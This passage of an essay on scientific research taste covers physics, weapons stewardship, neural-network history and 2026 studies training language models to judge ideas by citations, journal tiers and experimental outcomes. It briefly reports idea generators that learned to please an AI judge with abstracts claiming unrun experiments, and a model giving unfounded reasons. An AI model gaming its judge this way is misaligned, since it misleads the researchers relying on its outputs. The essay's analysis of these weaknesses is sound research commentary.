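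That experiment shows that an AI system can predict accurately without understanding, not that AI systems can't form theories. Mullainathan told *Nature* that an AI system's May 2026 disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture was a real conceptual advance, though one that drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

### Fundamental physics since the 1970s

In the mid-1970s, particle physicists completed the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and every force except gravity. Accelerator experiments have mostly confirmed it since, including with the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, so theorists who wanted to go further had few discrepancies to explain. They expect gravity and quantum effects to merge at energies about a million billion times those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator ever built.

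Many theorists chose problems by mathematical beauty instead, and by a related idea called naturalness. A theory is unnatural if its constants have to cancel to many decimal places to produce what we observe. The mass of the Higgs boson seems to need such a cancellation. Supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier partner, would make the cancellation automatic. Many theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find those partners soon after it started, but it has found none.

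In a similar earlier case, Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974 a single symmetry that united three of the fundamental forces and implied that protons occasionally decay. Physicists watched huge tanks of water for these decays in the 1980s and saw none, which ruled out the simplest version of the theory.

In *Lost in Math* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that theorists learn their sense of beauty from earlier successes and have no good reason to expect it to keep working. She recommends that they work on problems where theories contradict each other or the data. Einstein's problem was of this kind, but a lack of naturalness is not, because a theory with finely balanced constants is still consistent. Defenders of naturalness can point out that a similar argument let Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimate the mass of the charm quark in the 1970s, before anyone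 had found it, but several predictions based on naturalness have failed since.

The philosopher Richard Dawid has defended a different kind of reasoning, in a 2013 book and again in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017). Dawid's main example is string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and which no experiment has tested. There are three arguments:

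1. Physicists have searched hard for an alternative and found none. That is more likely if few alternatives exist, and if few exist, the theory they have is more likely to be right.
2. The theory explains things that nobody built it to explain.
3. Earlier theories in the same tradition had the same two features and later passed their tests, as the Standard Model did.

This list doesn't include beauty, and Dawid counts these facts as evidence even though string theory does not predict them. The obvious objection to the first argument is that physicists may have missed the alternatives, because the problem is too hard or because few people were paid to look. Dawid answers with the third argument, since a tradition that has often been right under these conditions has probably not overlooked much. This answer depends on which theories we count. The tradition's record looks good if we count the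 Standard Model, and much worse if we also count supersymmetry at the collider and the 1974 theory of proton decay.

String theory has given mathematicians useful ideas and other physicists useful tools, but after more than forty years, nobody knows whether the physicists who chose it showed good judgment about nature.

### Nuclear weapons after testing

The United States exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices between 1945 and 1992, then stopped testing. For a 1995 paper on the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed dozens of people from the weapons laboratories. Designers told them that computer codes left out some of the physics and approximated the rest, so a good designer needed to know when to distrust the output. Designers had learned this judgment by predicting the results of tests and comparing their predictions with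 what happened, usually supervised by someone more experienced. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers retired without passing on this judgment, a country could partly lose the ability to design weapons, even if it kept every document.

The historical evidence is suggestive. Soviet physicists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from spies and still took four years to build a copy, though much of that time went into producing the plutonium. The interviews with bomb designers also call for some caution, because many of them wanted testing to continue and had a reason to stress what only tests could teach.

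The laboratories replaced full tests with simulations far more powerful than their earlier ones, which they checked against the archive of old explosions and against new experiments on parts of the problem. They X-rayed mock weapons as they imploded, studied how plutonium ages and ran small underground experiments that stopped short of a chain reaction. For three decades the laboratory directors reported each year that they saw no need to resume testing. Some of the research corrected earlier guesses. In 2006 an independent panel of scientists called JASON found that the plutonium cores of most American weapons would last at least a century, about twice as long as previously estimated.

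The same laboratories did worse when they relied on their simulation codes for something new. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which cost about $3.5 billion, fires 192 lasers at a tiny capsule of hydrogen to fuse it. Simulations indicated that it would soon produce more energy than the lasers delivered, but a campaign to achieve this ended far short in 2012. The facility succeeded in December 2022, after ten years of experiments had shown the designers what the codes were missing. Simulation and partial experiments helped designers keep their judgment about familiar weapons, but people with the same training and codes were overconfident about a device that nobody had built.

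### Neural networks before large computers

Before about 2010, neural network researchers could run as many small experiments as they liked, but they lacked the computing power and labelled data to find out what a large network would do.

Expert judgment in this period was often poor. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks could not compute certain functions. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the work to networks with more layers would be sterile, though they said somebody should check. Many researchers treated the question as settled. Those who kept working on networks had little evidence for them beyond the fact that brains work. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had a network that read handwritten postcodes, but in the 1990s other methods did about as well on small problems and were easier to analyse. Those experiments alone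 gave researchers no strong reason to favour networks.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network with 60 million parameters on 1.2 million photographs, using two graphics cards for about six days. It misclassified 15% of test images, against 26% for the best competing method. The basic design and training procedure dated from the 1980s, but the experiment was larger than earlier ones.

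Many of the believers' other bets failed, so better taste alone may not explain their success. Hinton spent years on Boltzmann machines, a type of network that few people now use. In 2006 he and others found that they could train deep networks by preparing one layer at a time. Many researchers thought this step was essential until larger labelled datasets made it unnecessary. Researchers outside the field were making long bets with just as little evidence. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars on computers for logical reasoning, and the Cyc project began writing down common sense by hand in 1984. Neither produced the general intelligence that its supporters hoped for.

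### Learning from observation

Astronomy and geology have made steady progress even though researchers cannot rerun a supernova or an ice age. The philosopher Carol Cleland explained why in a 2002 paper comparing historical and experimental science. A past event usually leaves many separate traces, and a fraction of them is enough to show that it happened. Predicting the future is harder, because one missing condition can change the result. Historical scientists therefore propose several explanations and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that fits one of them much better than the others.

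For example, in 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues reported unusual amounts of iridium, a metal common in asteroids, in rock from the time when the dinosaurs died out. An asteroid impact should also have left deformed minerals and a crater, so geologists could test the idea by looking for them instead of running an experiment. By 1991 they had found both.

Derek Turner, another philosopher, objects that time also destroys traces, so some questions about the past may have no answer. The traces that survive can be expensive to find. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, with good evidence from matching fossils and coastlines. Fifty years of studying rocks on land did not teach most geologists that this was the best idea in their field, and they rejected it until ships carrying magnetometers surveyed the sea floor in the 1950s and 1960s.

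Still, astronomers can test their ideas against observations, which string theorists lack. Telescopes show millions of stars at every stage of life, so an astronomer can often check an idea within a week using data that someone else collected. This may be why Shanteau counted astronomers among the experts who judge well. It also suggests that an AI system short of experiments would learn much more in a field with rich archives of observations than in one that has mostly theory.

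### The theories that nobody remembers

Stories like Einstein's make theory without experiments look more reliable than it is, because textbooks leave out most of the failures. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are knotted rings in an invisible fluid. The theory was wrong, but it was beautiful and offered an explanation for why atoms are stable and come in distinct kinds. Leading physicists admired it and worked on it for about twenty years.

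Bayes' rule shows what is missing from a record that contains only successes. The odds that a beautiful theory is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{beautiful})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{beautiful})}=\frac{P(\text{beautiful}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{beautiful}\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

To judge whether beauty is evidence that a theory is right, we need to know how many right theories are beautiful and how many wrong ones are. Textbooks let us estimate only the first. Suppose that 5% of serious proposals are right and that 90% of those are beautiful. If only 10% of wrong proposals are beautiful, a beautiful proposal has a 32% chance of being right. If 80% of them are, the chance is less than 6%. Both possibilities fit the textbooks equally well. Someone could count the forgotten proposals in old journals, but a reader who learns only the famous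 cases will trust beauty too much.

### Acquiring taste and keeping it

The people who chose well in these fields had learned to judge in settings with more feedback. Before working on gravity, Einstein had written about molecules, light and heat, where experiments were plentiful. The older weapons designers had seen their own predictions succeed or fail, and neural network researchers ran small experiments constantly. These cases are better evidence about how long good taste lasts once experiments stop, since none of them shows someone acquiring it without experiments.

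Einstein spent most of his last thirty years looking, without success, for a theory that would unite gravity and electromagnetism, and he had no observations to guide him. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) recounts Werner Heisenberg's surprise in 1926 on hearing that Einstein no longer thought theories should stay close to what physicists can observe. Einstein justified the new approach partly by his recollection of how general relativity had succeeded. He had come to give mathematics most of the credit, although he had also relied heavily on physical arguments, and Mercury's orbit had shown that earlier equations were wrong. One great success is limited evidence about which methods work, and even the person who achieved it can misjudge why it happened.

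The closest examples of people acquiring taste without full experiments are younger string theorists, who have never seen a test of their theory, and US nuclear weapons designers hired after test explosions stopped in 1992. Both groups get some feedback. String theorists can find inconsistencies in their calculations, and weapons designers can compare simulations with data from old tests. But nobody can tell whether either group judges as well as its teachers did, because finding out would require the experiments they lack.

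An AI system would have one advantage over both groups, because a trained model can be copied and kept indefinitely. Weapons laboratories had to worry that their best designers would retire. The model's judgment could still go out of date as the field changed, and its owners would need new results to notice.

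## What can a model learn from the written record of research?

In the research literature, citations, journal acceptances and reviewers' ratings are evidence of what scientists approved of, while tables of results are evidence of what worked in their experiments. These can differ, because scientists may widely admire an idea that fails in the laboratory or take no interest in a method that works.

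Choosing an experiment well takes knowledge of both past results and what other scientists approve of. In the value-of-information formula, past results help estimate the chance that an idea works. Other scientists' approval is the only large body of evidence about an idea's payoff in basic research. A model that learned to predict approval would therefore help mainly with problem selection, while one that learned to predict results would help mainly with experimental taste.

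### Learning from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict citations and then used it to teach another model to propose ideas. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers on the preprint site arXiv. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same date, but one had clearly more citations. 83% of the pairs were from physics.

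The model read both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned in writing, and predicted which paper had more citations. It answered each question eight times, earning a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Training, a form of reinforcement learning, used these rewards to make answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

Tong and colleagues tested the resulting judge on 1,000 new pairs. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so they asked every question in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first paper scores zero. Training raised the smallest model's score from 5% to 62%, and much of that gain may have come from learning to ignore the order.

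The best judge, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% to 82.7% with training. GPT-5.4, a leading commercial model, scored 81.6% without this training. Large models apparently learn from ordinary text most of what a title and abstract reveal about future citations.

A judge could do well on this test by recognising the topics of famous authors, so Tong and colleagues ran several checks. The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its citation data ended. Its gain from training was just as large on papers that appeared after the underlying model's release and so could not have been in that model's training data. Training still added 8 to 12 points when both papers came from the same computer scientist in the same quarter, or covered very similar topics. It also improved predictions of conference reviewers' scores and, by a smaller 5.6 points, of citations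 to biology preprints from another site.

These checks make it unlikely that prestige explains the whole effect, but they do not rule out fashion, because one person's papers can differ in how fashionable their topics are. The test also favoured papers that were cited quickly, since the 2025 papers had only about 7 to 19 months to collect citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers attract few citations at first. A judge trained on physics citations from the 1990s would probably have learned to favour string theory, and that preference would have predicted citations well whether or not string theory was a good topic to work on.

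Some measures of taste explicitly include prestige. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) score papers with an index that weights citations at 29.5%, journal prestige at 15.3%, and the team's size and international spread at 10.1%. They set the weights by measuring how well each feature predicted citations and journal prestige in about 1,000 quantum physics papers. A model can score well on this benchmark partly by favouring papers from large international teams, although a team's size and spread have nothing to do with the idea itself.

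### From judging ideas to proposing them

Tong and colleagues then used a small, 4-billion-parameter version of their judge to train an idea generator. Given a highly cited paper from 2025, the generator produced eight follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. The judge compared all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

After training, the larger of two generators beat its earlier version in 81.5% of comparisons. Another generator was trained with the same small model as judge, but before that model had learned about citations. It won 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the citation record. Against three leading commercial models, the first generator won 54% of the time on average, but it lost to Gemini 3 Pro.

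Three language models decided all these contests by majority vote on which idea would be cited more. Tong and colleagues defend this method by noting that it picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. That is weaker support than it seems, because the real papers, unlike the ideas in these contests, did not come from a writer trained over thousands of rounds to please a similar judge. In one published example, the winning abstract describes successful experiments that nobody had run, and one of the three models chose it partly for being "better-branded".

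*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes the same weakness in another system. Its judge treated the citations in an idea as a sign that it was unoriginal, and rated a version with bolder, unchecked claims as more novel. Tong and colleagues accept that the real test would be to carry out some of the ideas. Until someone does, their results are much better evidence that a model can learn to predict citations than that it can learn to have good ideas.

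### Learning from journal rankings

Gong and colleagues object that citations arrive years after the decision to pursue an idea and depend partly on the authors' connections. They instead used the journal that published each article, because acceptance records a decision by editors and reviewers. Experts sorted journals into four tiers in each of eight fields: psychology, economics, communication, sociology, political science, management, business and finance, and public administration. Gong and colleagues then reduced each article to a short pitch containing only its question and theoretical framing, without methods, results or names.

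They fine-tuned small language models, continuing their training on a few thousand pitches per field, each labelled with the correct tier. Training 24 models, three for each field, cost about $80 in fees and took 72 hours of graphics-processor time. The test pitches came from articles published after June 2025. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, while the accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

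In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The best fine-tuned model put 59.2% of pitches in the right tier, compared with 41.6% for the editors' majority vote and an average of 31.1% for 11 frontier models. The editors' figure excludes the quarter of pitches on which their vote tied.

The gap partly reflects how well each judge knew the scale. Six of the 11 frontier models never put a pitch in the lowest tier, so they misjudged every pitch that belonged there, a quarter of the total. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches came from the better journal, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% after. The editors also had trouble with the scale. They hardly agreed on exact tiers but agreed moderately on which pitches were better. Each editor had rated only eight pitches, while the fine-tuned models were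 trained on 4,479 examples of where the boundaries lay.

It is also possible that the models learned which topics and styles each journal tends to publish. Gong and colleagues reply that surface cues cannot explain the results, because the same models scored near chance before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning is how a model would learn which cues go with which tier. The study provides a better test by cutting the pitches down to brief statements of the idea. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a much smaller model's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The small model seems to have relied heavily on details of presentation, and GPT-4.1 much less.

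If the models learned exactly what top journals accept, they would also learn the journals' faults. Gong and colleagues warn of a documented bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. An automated researcher that chose its problems by these standards might produce respectable papers indefinitely while avoiding the questions that would change the field.

Direct fine-tuning also beat reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for reasoning its way to the right tier, much like Tong and colleagues' judge, reached 40.3%, well below every directly fine-tuned model. Gong and colleagues suggest that taste is tacit, as Polanyi argued, and that putting the reasons into words therefore makes the judgment worse. But Tong and colleagues' judge shows that reinforcement learning can work on the simpler task of choosing between two papers. In either case, a model's written reasons may not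 accurately describe how it reaches its verdict.

### Learning one researcher's taste

A field's average taste may not match that of any individual researcher in it. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn a single researcher's taste. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 AI-written ideas, and Gu and colleagues trained a separate judge on each set of ratings. Each PhD researcher's judge ranked pairs of new ideas the same way the researcher did, 77% of the time for one and 80% for the other.

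The two people shared much of this taste, however. A judge trained on either person's ratings predicted the other's preferences about 75% of the time. The language models' ratings were a worse substitute. A judge trained on ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, matched the two people's preferences 54% and 46% of the time, which is close to chance. Part of the difference may come from the extra background literature this judge was given.

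Gu and colleagues then used each judge to train an idea generator. The two people preferred their own generator's idea to one from GPT-4.1 in 36 of 60 comparisons. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 8% of the time. The training also needed a second model to check the ideas for novelty, feasibility and honesty. Gu and colleagues trained one generator on a language model's taste without this check, rewarding only predicted preference. The same language model chose the full system's idea over this generator's in 69 of 76 cases.

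*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns one person's taste from 15 comparisons. Rating 2,000 ideas would take that person 33 hours at a minute each. The system scores each proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and depth, learns how researchers in general weigh them, and then adjusts the weights for the individual. It captured opposite preferences among quantum computing researchers choosing between the same two proposals.

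This is a fast form of apprenticeship, with the same limitation. The system learns what the researcher likes but has no way to check whether the researcher is right.

### Learning what works

Experimental results give a model something firmer to learn from. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, in which experts voted no better than chance on 45 pairs of ideas, also describes a model trained to predict the better idea in a pair. Each pair consisted of two competing methods from conference papers, described without their results, and was labelled with the method that won on most of at least three benchmarks. The model was GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and allowed to search papers from before June 2024. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after that date.

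The system chose the winner 77% of the time, counting a pair as correct only if it chose correctly with the pair shown in both orders. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, which the paper treats as guessing. But random guesses would score only 25% under this rule, so the model probably had some ability, but its sensitivity to order hid it. On the 45 pairs that the experts judged, the system got 29 right and the experts 22, a difference that could be partly luck.

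Papers usually report that their own new method won, so a model could score well just by picking the newer idea. However, the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also made little difference. A language model then proposed hundreds of other possible shortcuts, and the 289 that applied to a suitable share of the pairs were tested. Accuracy averaged 81% where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% where it pointed to the wrong one. The system somewhat favours complex and specialised ideas, but not enough to explain its success.

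The most informative test used unpublished ideas. Researchers in an earlier study had tested 35 new ideas for prompting language models, spending an average of 103 hours on each, and 33 gave a clear result against a baseline. The system correctly predicted 21 of those 33 results, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

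*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar accuracy from a model with only 8 billion parameters. The model was trained on public leaderboards for language tasks, then tested on recent results from other areas, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules.

| Test | Trained model | Comparison |
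|---|---|---|
| Newer AI papers, 1,585 pairs | 77.0% | 51.4%, GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning |
| Language research, 45 pairs | 64.4% | 48.9%, experts' majority vote |
| Unpublished ideas, 33 pairs | 63.6% | none |
| Mule and colleagues, language leaderboards, 869 pairs | 77.1% | 61.1%, GPT-5 |
| Mule and colleagues, other areas since 2024, 705 pairs | 45.7% | 46.0%, GPT-5 |

The trained model's advantage over GPT-5 disappeared on the new areas. On the language leaderboards, the test ideas came from the same years and often the same benchmarks as the training ideas, so the model could use what it had learned about similar ideas. Versions that reasoned in writing did slightly better on the new areas, but some of their reasoning was unfounded. One version often justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent" even when neither description gave a date.

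Even modest accuracy is useful to someone with many ideas and few experiments. If idea quality and the model's ratings both follow a bell curve, a judge that picks the better of two random ideas with probability *a* has a predictive validity of

$$r=\sin\!\left(\pi\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\right)$$

An accuracy of 63.6% then gives a predictive validity of about 0.41, and 77% gives 0.75. By the earlier rule, the proposal chosen as the best of 100 would be about 1.0 and 1.9 standard deviations better than average, respectively. These figures are somewhat high because the benchmarks leave out ties, which are the hardest pairs to rank. Still, a model can rank 100 ideas in minutes, while testing them at 103 hours each would take more than 10,000 hours of skilled work.

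### Predicting results in neuroscience

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier test in neuroscience, a laboratory science. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, they built a benchmark called BrainBench from 200 abstracts published in 2023. Neuroscientists on the team rewrote each abstract to change the finding but keep the background and methods, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task was to pick the original, and a language model's choice was the version to which it assigned a higher probability. Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, against 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Counting only the answers from people who rated themselves most expert on an item raised the human score to 66.2%.

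Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the abstracts. The models showed clear signs of having memorised the Gettysburg Address, which appears many times in the training text of most models, but not the test abstracts. They did no better on articles from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as preprints. The team also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test articles, and it also beat the human experts.

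The models therefore knew something general about neuroscience papers, but it may not have been much like a neuroscientist's insight. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also do very well on BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. The AI-outcomes benchmark paper describes BrainBench as easy, since the models only have to tell a real abstract from an edited copy. Luo and colleagues partly answer this by showing that accuracy dropped sharply when the models saw only the altered sentences, so the models were using the background and methods as well. But scientists write the background of a real abstract after they know the result, and it may contain hints that no plan for an experiment would.

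Models do much worse when they have to predict a result without this help. In *SciPredict*, the models scored between 14% and 26%, about as well as the specialists. Unlike the specialists, they were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. On BrainBench, models were more often right when they were more confident. Some of this difference may come from how confidence was measured. Luo and colleagues used the probabilities inside the model, and they warn that asking a model in words may give less reliable judgments.

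Choosing good experiments takes more than predicting results well, because an experiment adds little information if a model can already forecast its result with confidence. Luo and colleagues worry that scientists will drop a study because a model predicts it will fail, when the model may only be repeating an error in the literature that the study could have exposed. The models also tended to find the same items difficult, with an average correlation of 0.75 between models, compared with 0.15 between models and people, so asking several models is much less of a safeguard than asking a model and a person.

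### What the record leaves out

Published papers are biased towards successes, so a model trained on them will overestimate how often new ideas work. Suppose that one new method in ten beats the existing one, but nine in ten published methods do. A model trained on those papers would start by giving a new method a 90% chance of beating the existing one, when the true chance is 10%. If it then received evidence that is five times as likely when a method is better as when it isn't, its estimate would rise to 98%, when the correct figure is 36%.

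The model could still rank ideas correctly, since the error would inflate its estimates for all of them. Benchmarks that compare two published ideas would not reveal the error. But a laboratory deciding whether to run an experiment needs the actual probability of success. The missing failures are recorded in laboratories' own files and in collections such as Jaffe and Sherburn's. A company that kept complete records of its experiments could train a better-calibrated model than anyone could from published papers.

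The record also describes research after it is finished. Gong and colleagues removed methods and results from their pitches, but the questions still came from completed articles, whose authors may have changed the question to fit what they found. Fan and colleagues address part of this problem by using later evidence only in training. One model uses the outcome of a line of research to correct the guidelines that a second model follows, and a filter rejects any correction that would reveal the outcome. The second model then judges from the proposal alone. But they reconstructed the proposals from existing research, which leaves out ideas that scientists considered and never pursued, so the model gets little practice at rejecting questions that nobody thought worth answering.

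Finally, a field's standards change. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent articles, though it also trained on a quarter fewer examples. It placed about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, because competition for the best journals had increased. This suggests that taste learned from a field's articles goes out of date slowly over five or ten ordinary years, but it doesn't show what happens when a discovery changes which questions make sense. Retraining on newer articles costs little money, but those articles exist only because people kept running experiments.

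## When can simulations and small tests replace costly experiments?

Researchers can get new results from substitutes for full-sized experiments. Drug companies test compounds on cells and animals before giving them to people, and AI companies try training methods on small models before large ones. These substitutes cost much less, so researchers can try many more ideas. But some ideas will score well only because of the substitute's errors. This is a smaller problem when the substitute's scores closely track the full experiment's results.

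### What an imperfect stand-in is worth

Suppose a researcher scores *n* candidates with a stand-in and picks the one with the highest score. Let *V* be a candidate's true value and *S* its score, both in standard deviations from the average, and assume that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Their correlation *r* is the stand-in's predictive validity. Then

$$V = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

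where *ε* stands for everything about the candidate's value that the score misses. Because *ε* is independent of the score, it averages zero even for the top-scoring candidate. This gives the rule used earlier for ranking proposals, that the winner's expected true value is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{winner}}] = r\,m_n$$

where *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution.

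| Predictive validity | 10 candidates | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 | 3.08 |

Picking the best of 1,000 candidates using a stand-in with a validity of 0.5 gives a winner 1.62 standard deviations above average. With a validity of 0.65, picking from only 100 candidates gives 1.63, so the increase in validity helps about as much as testing ten times as many candidates. Adding candidates also has diminishing returns. Going from 10 to 100 raises the winner's margin above average by 63%, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by only 19%.

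The formula also shows how cheap a stand-in must be to be worth using. The full experiment has a validity of 1, so a researcher who runs ten of them gets a winner 1.54 above average. A stand-in with a validity of 0.5 needs about 570 candidates to do as well. If ideas cost nothing, the stand-in is the better choice when each test costs less than about 1/57 as much as a full experiment. At a validity of 0.2, matching the ten full experiments would take tens of trillions of candidates.

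### Why cheaper screening produced fewer drugs

Drug companies can test far more drug candidates than they used to. Through the 1980s and 1990s, a new way of making compounds let each chemist produce perhaps 800 times as many a year, and the cost of testing a library of compounds has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years.

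Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, show how a fall in predictive validity could explain this. They use the same bell curves to calculate what share of the candidates that pass a screen would succeed in patients. Suppose one compound in 100 would make a good drug, and a company develops only those that score in the top thousandth on its screen. With a validity of 0.5, about 23% of them would succeed. The company could raise that to about 35% either by screening ten times as many compounds and keeping only the top ten-thousandth, or by raising the validity to 0.6. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a change of 0.1 in validity as noise.

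Scannell and Bosley propose that the drug industry used up its best laboratory and animal models. A model that predicts well leads to a good treatment, so researchers move on to diseases whose models predict badly. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, a review of drug development, cites stroke as a case where researchers have found no evidence that animal results carry over to patients, despite massive investment. Scannell and Bosley also blame enthusiasm for molecular tests, which are fast and easy to count. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors tried far fewer compounds but watched their effects in people, which is about as valid as a test can be.

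The calculation shows only that this explanation could account for the decline. Nobody has measured the average validity of the industry's stand-ins over time, and Scannell and Bosley call their account a hypothesis. New drugs also have to improve on a growing stock of good old ones, which could explain part of the decline. The rise in approvals from about 2012 gives the hypothesis some support, because many of the new drugs were for cancers and rare diseases with simple genetic causes, where models predict better.

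Validity is hard to manage because it is expensive to measure. By the usual approximation for correlations, it takes about 80 full experiments to tell a validity of 0.65 from one of 0.5. Some of those experiments should test candidates that the stand-in scored badly, but companies rarely develop these. Experimental taste includes a feel for how far to trust a model. Scannell and Bosley suspect that experienced scientists often have this feel, and recommend that they act on it even if that means screening a tenth as many compounds.

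### Pilots in machine learning

An AI laboratory can more easily check whether its stand-ins are valid, because many of its full experiments take only hours. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested two stand-ins inside an automated researcher that writes programs to solve machine-learning problems. At each step, the researcher writes 15 variations of its best program so far but runs only one. A language model chooses which one to run by comparing them in a knockout tournament. In one version, the language model only reads the plans, the code and the scores of earlier programs. In the other, it can first run small pilots for five minutes on a graphics processor.

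Foster and colleagues gave each version 24 hours on each of 20 problems and repeated everything ten times. A score of 0 matches the worst agent's result, and 1 matches the best published one. For comparison, they ran all 15 variations at every step and kept the best, without counting the extra time.

| How the agent chose a variation | Average score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
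| By reading | 0.711 | 42% |
| By reading and running pilots | 0.729 | 70% |
| By running all 15 | 0.748 | 100% |

The reading version reached the random version's 24-hour score in 14.9 hours, and the pilot version reached it in 15.5. The pilot version fell behind at first because its pilots used up time. But results varied a lot between runs. On a randomly chosen problem, either version beat the random version only about 59% of the time, and the low end of the margin of error was just above 50%.

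A stand-in with validity *r* should capture a share *r* of the gain from perfect choices, according to the selection formula. Foster and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on pairs of programs from earlier runs. It picked the more promising program 64.7% of the time by reading and 78.5% of the time after five-minute pilots. Those rates correspond to validities of about 0.44 and 0.78, so the formula gives shares of about 44% and 78%, close to the 42% and 70% in the table. Some of the match may be luck, because the main experiment used a different model and the pairs left out near-ties.

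Running the pilots longer improved accuracy only slightly, to 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours. Accuracy depended more on what the pilots left out. Pilots that trained on only part of the data were less reliable, and accuracy dropped sharply when a pilot removed the learning-rate schedule (the plan for how fast the model learns) or the data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples). Many of the programs depended on those features. Most other shortcuts did not reduce accuracy.

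Even the reading version depended on earlier experiments. Language models were right 68% of the time when they cited measured results from earlier programs, and 62% when they didn't. Their choices were slightly worse when they argued from a program's architecture. The models also learned nothing lasting from the pilots, because Foster and colleagues never updated them. To develop taste, a system would have to keep the results and train on them.

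### Gains that appear only at large scale

A five-minute pilot is not much smaller than a run of a few hours, but the largest training runs use millions of times more computing power than a typical small test, and some methods behave differently at that scale.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the sources of past gains in training efficiency. Better algorithms had earlier been estimated to have made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main improvements from a small model and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for other improvements still left the total below a hundredfold.

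They attribute most of the missing gain to two changes whose benefit grows with computing power. The larger change is the switch from LSTMs, which process text one word at a time, to the transformer, introduced in 2017. In their experiments, a transformer needed about 8 times less computing power than an LSTM to reach modest accuracy and 29 times less to reach higher accuracy. Extending the trend gives a gain of about 77 times at 2017 levels of computing power and several hundred times at 2023 levels.

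The second change corrected an error that came partly from small tests. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. Researchers later traced its faults partly to the small size of the models used to derive it. A better rule, known as Chinchilla, replaced it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch saved nearly three-quarters of the computing power at 2023 scale, though they don't know how many companies had followed the old rule.

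Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested seemed to help about equally at every scale they tried, so small tests would have measured their value correctly. But small tests would have badly underestimated the transformer, which mattered most. The researchers add that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, and a laboratory that ran only small tests would discard these methods.

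One remedy is to test at several sizes and follow the trend. Suppose a new method is 0.8 times as efficient as the old one in the smallest test, 1.2 times in a test ten times larger, and 1.8 times in one ten times larger again. Researchers who saw only the first result would drop the method. But if the ratio keeps growing by half with each tenfold increase in size, the new method will be about nine times as efficient after four more increases. Errors in the trend also grow with each increase. If the ratio grew by only a fifth each time after the third test, the new method would end up less than four times as efficient.

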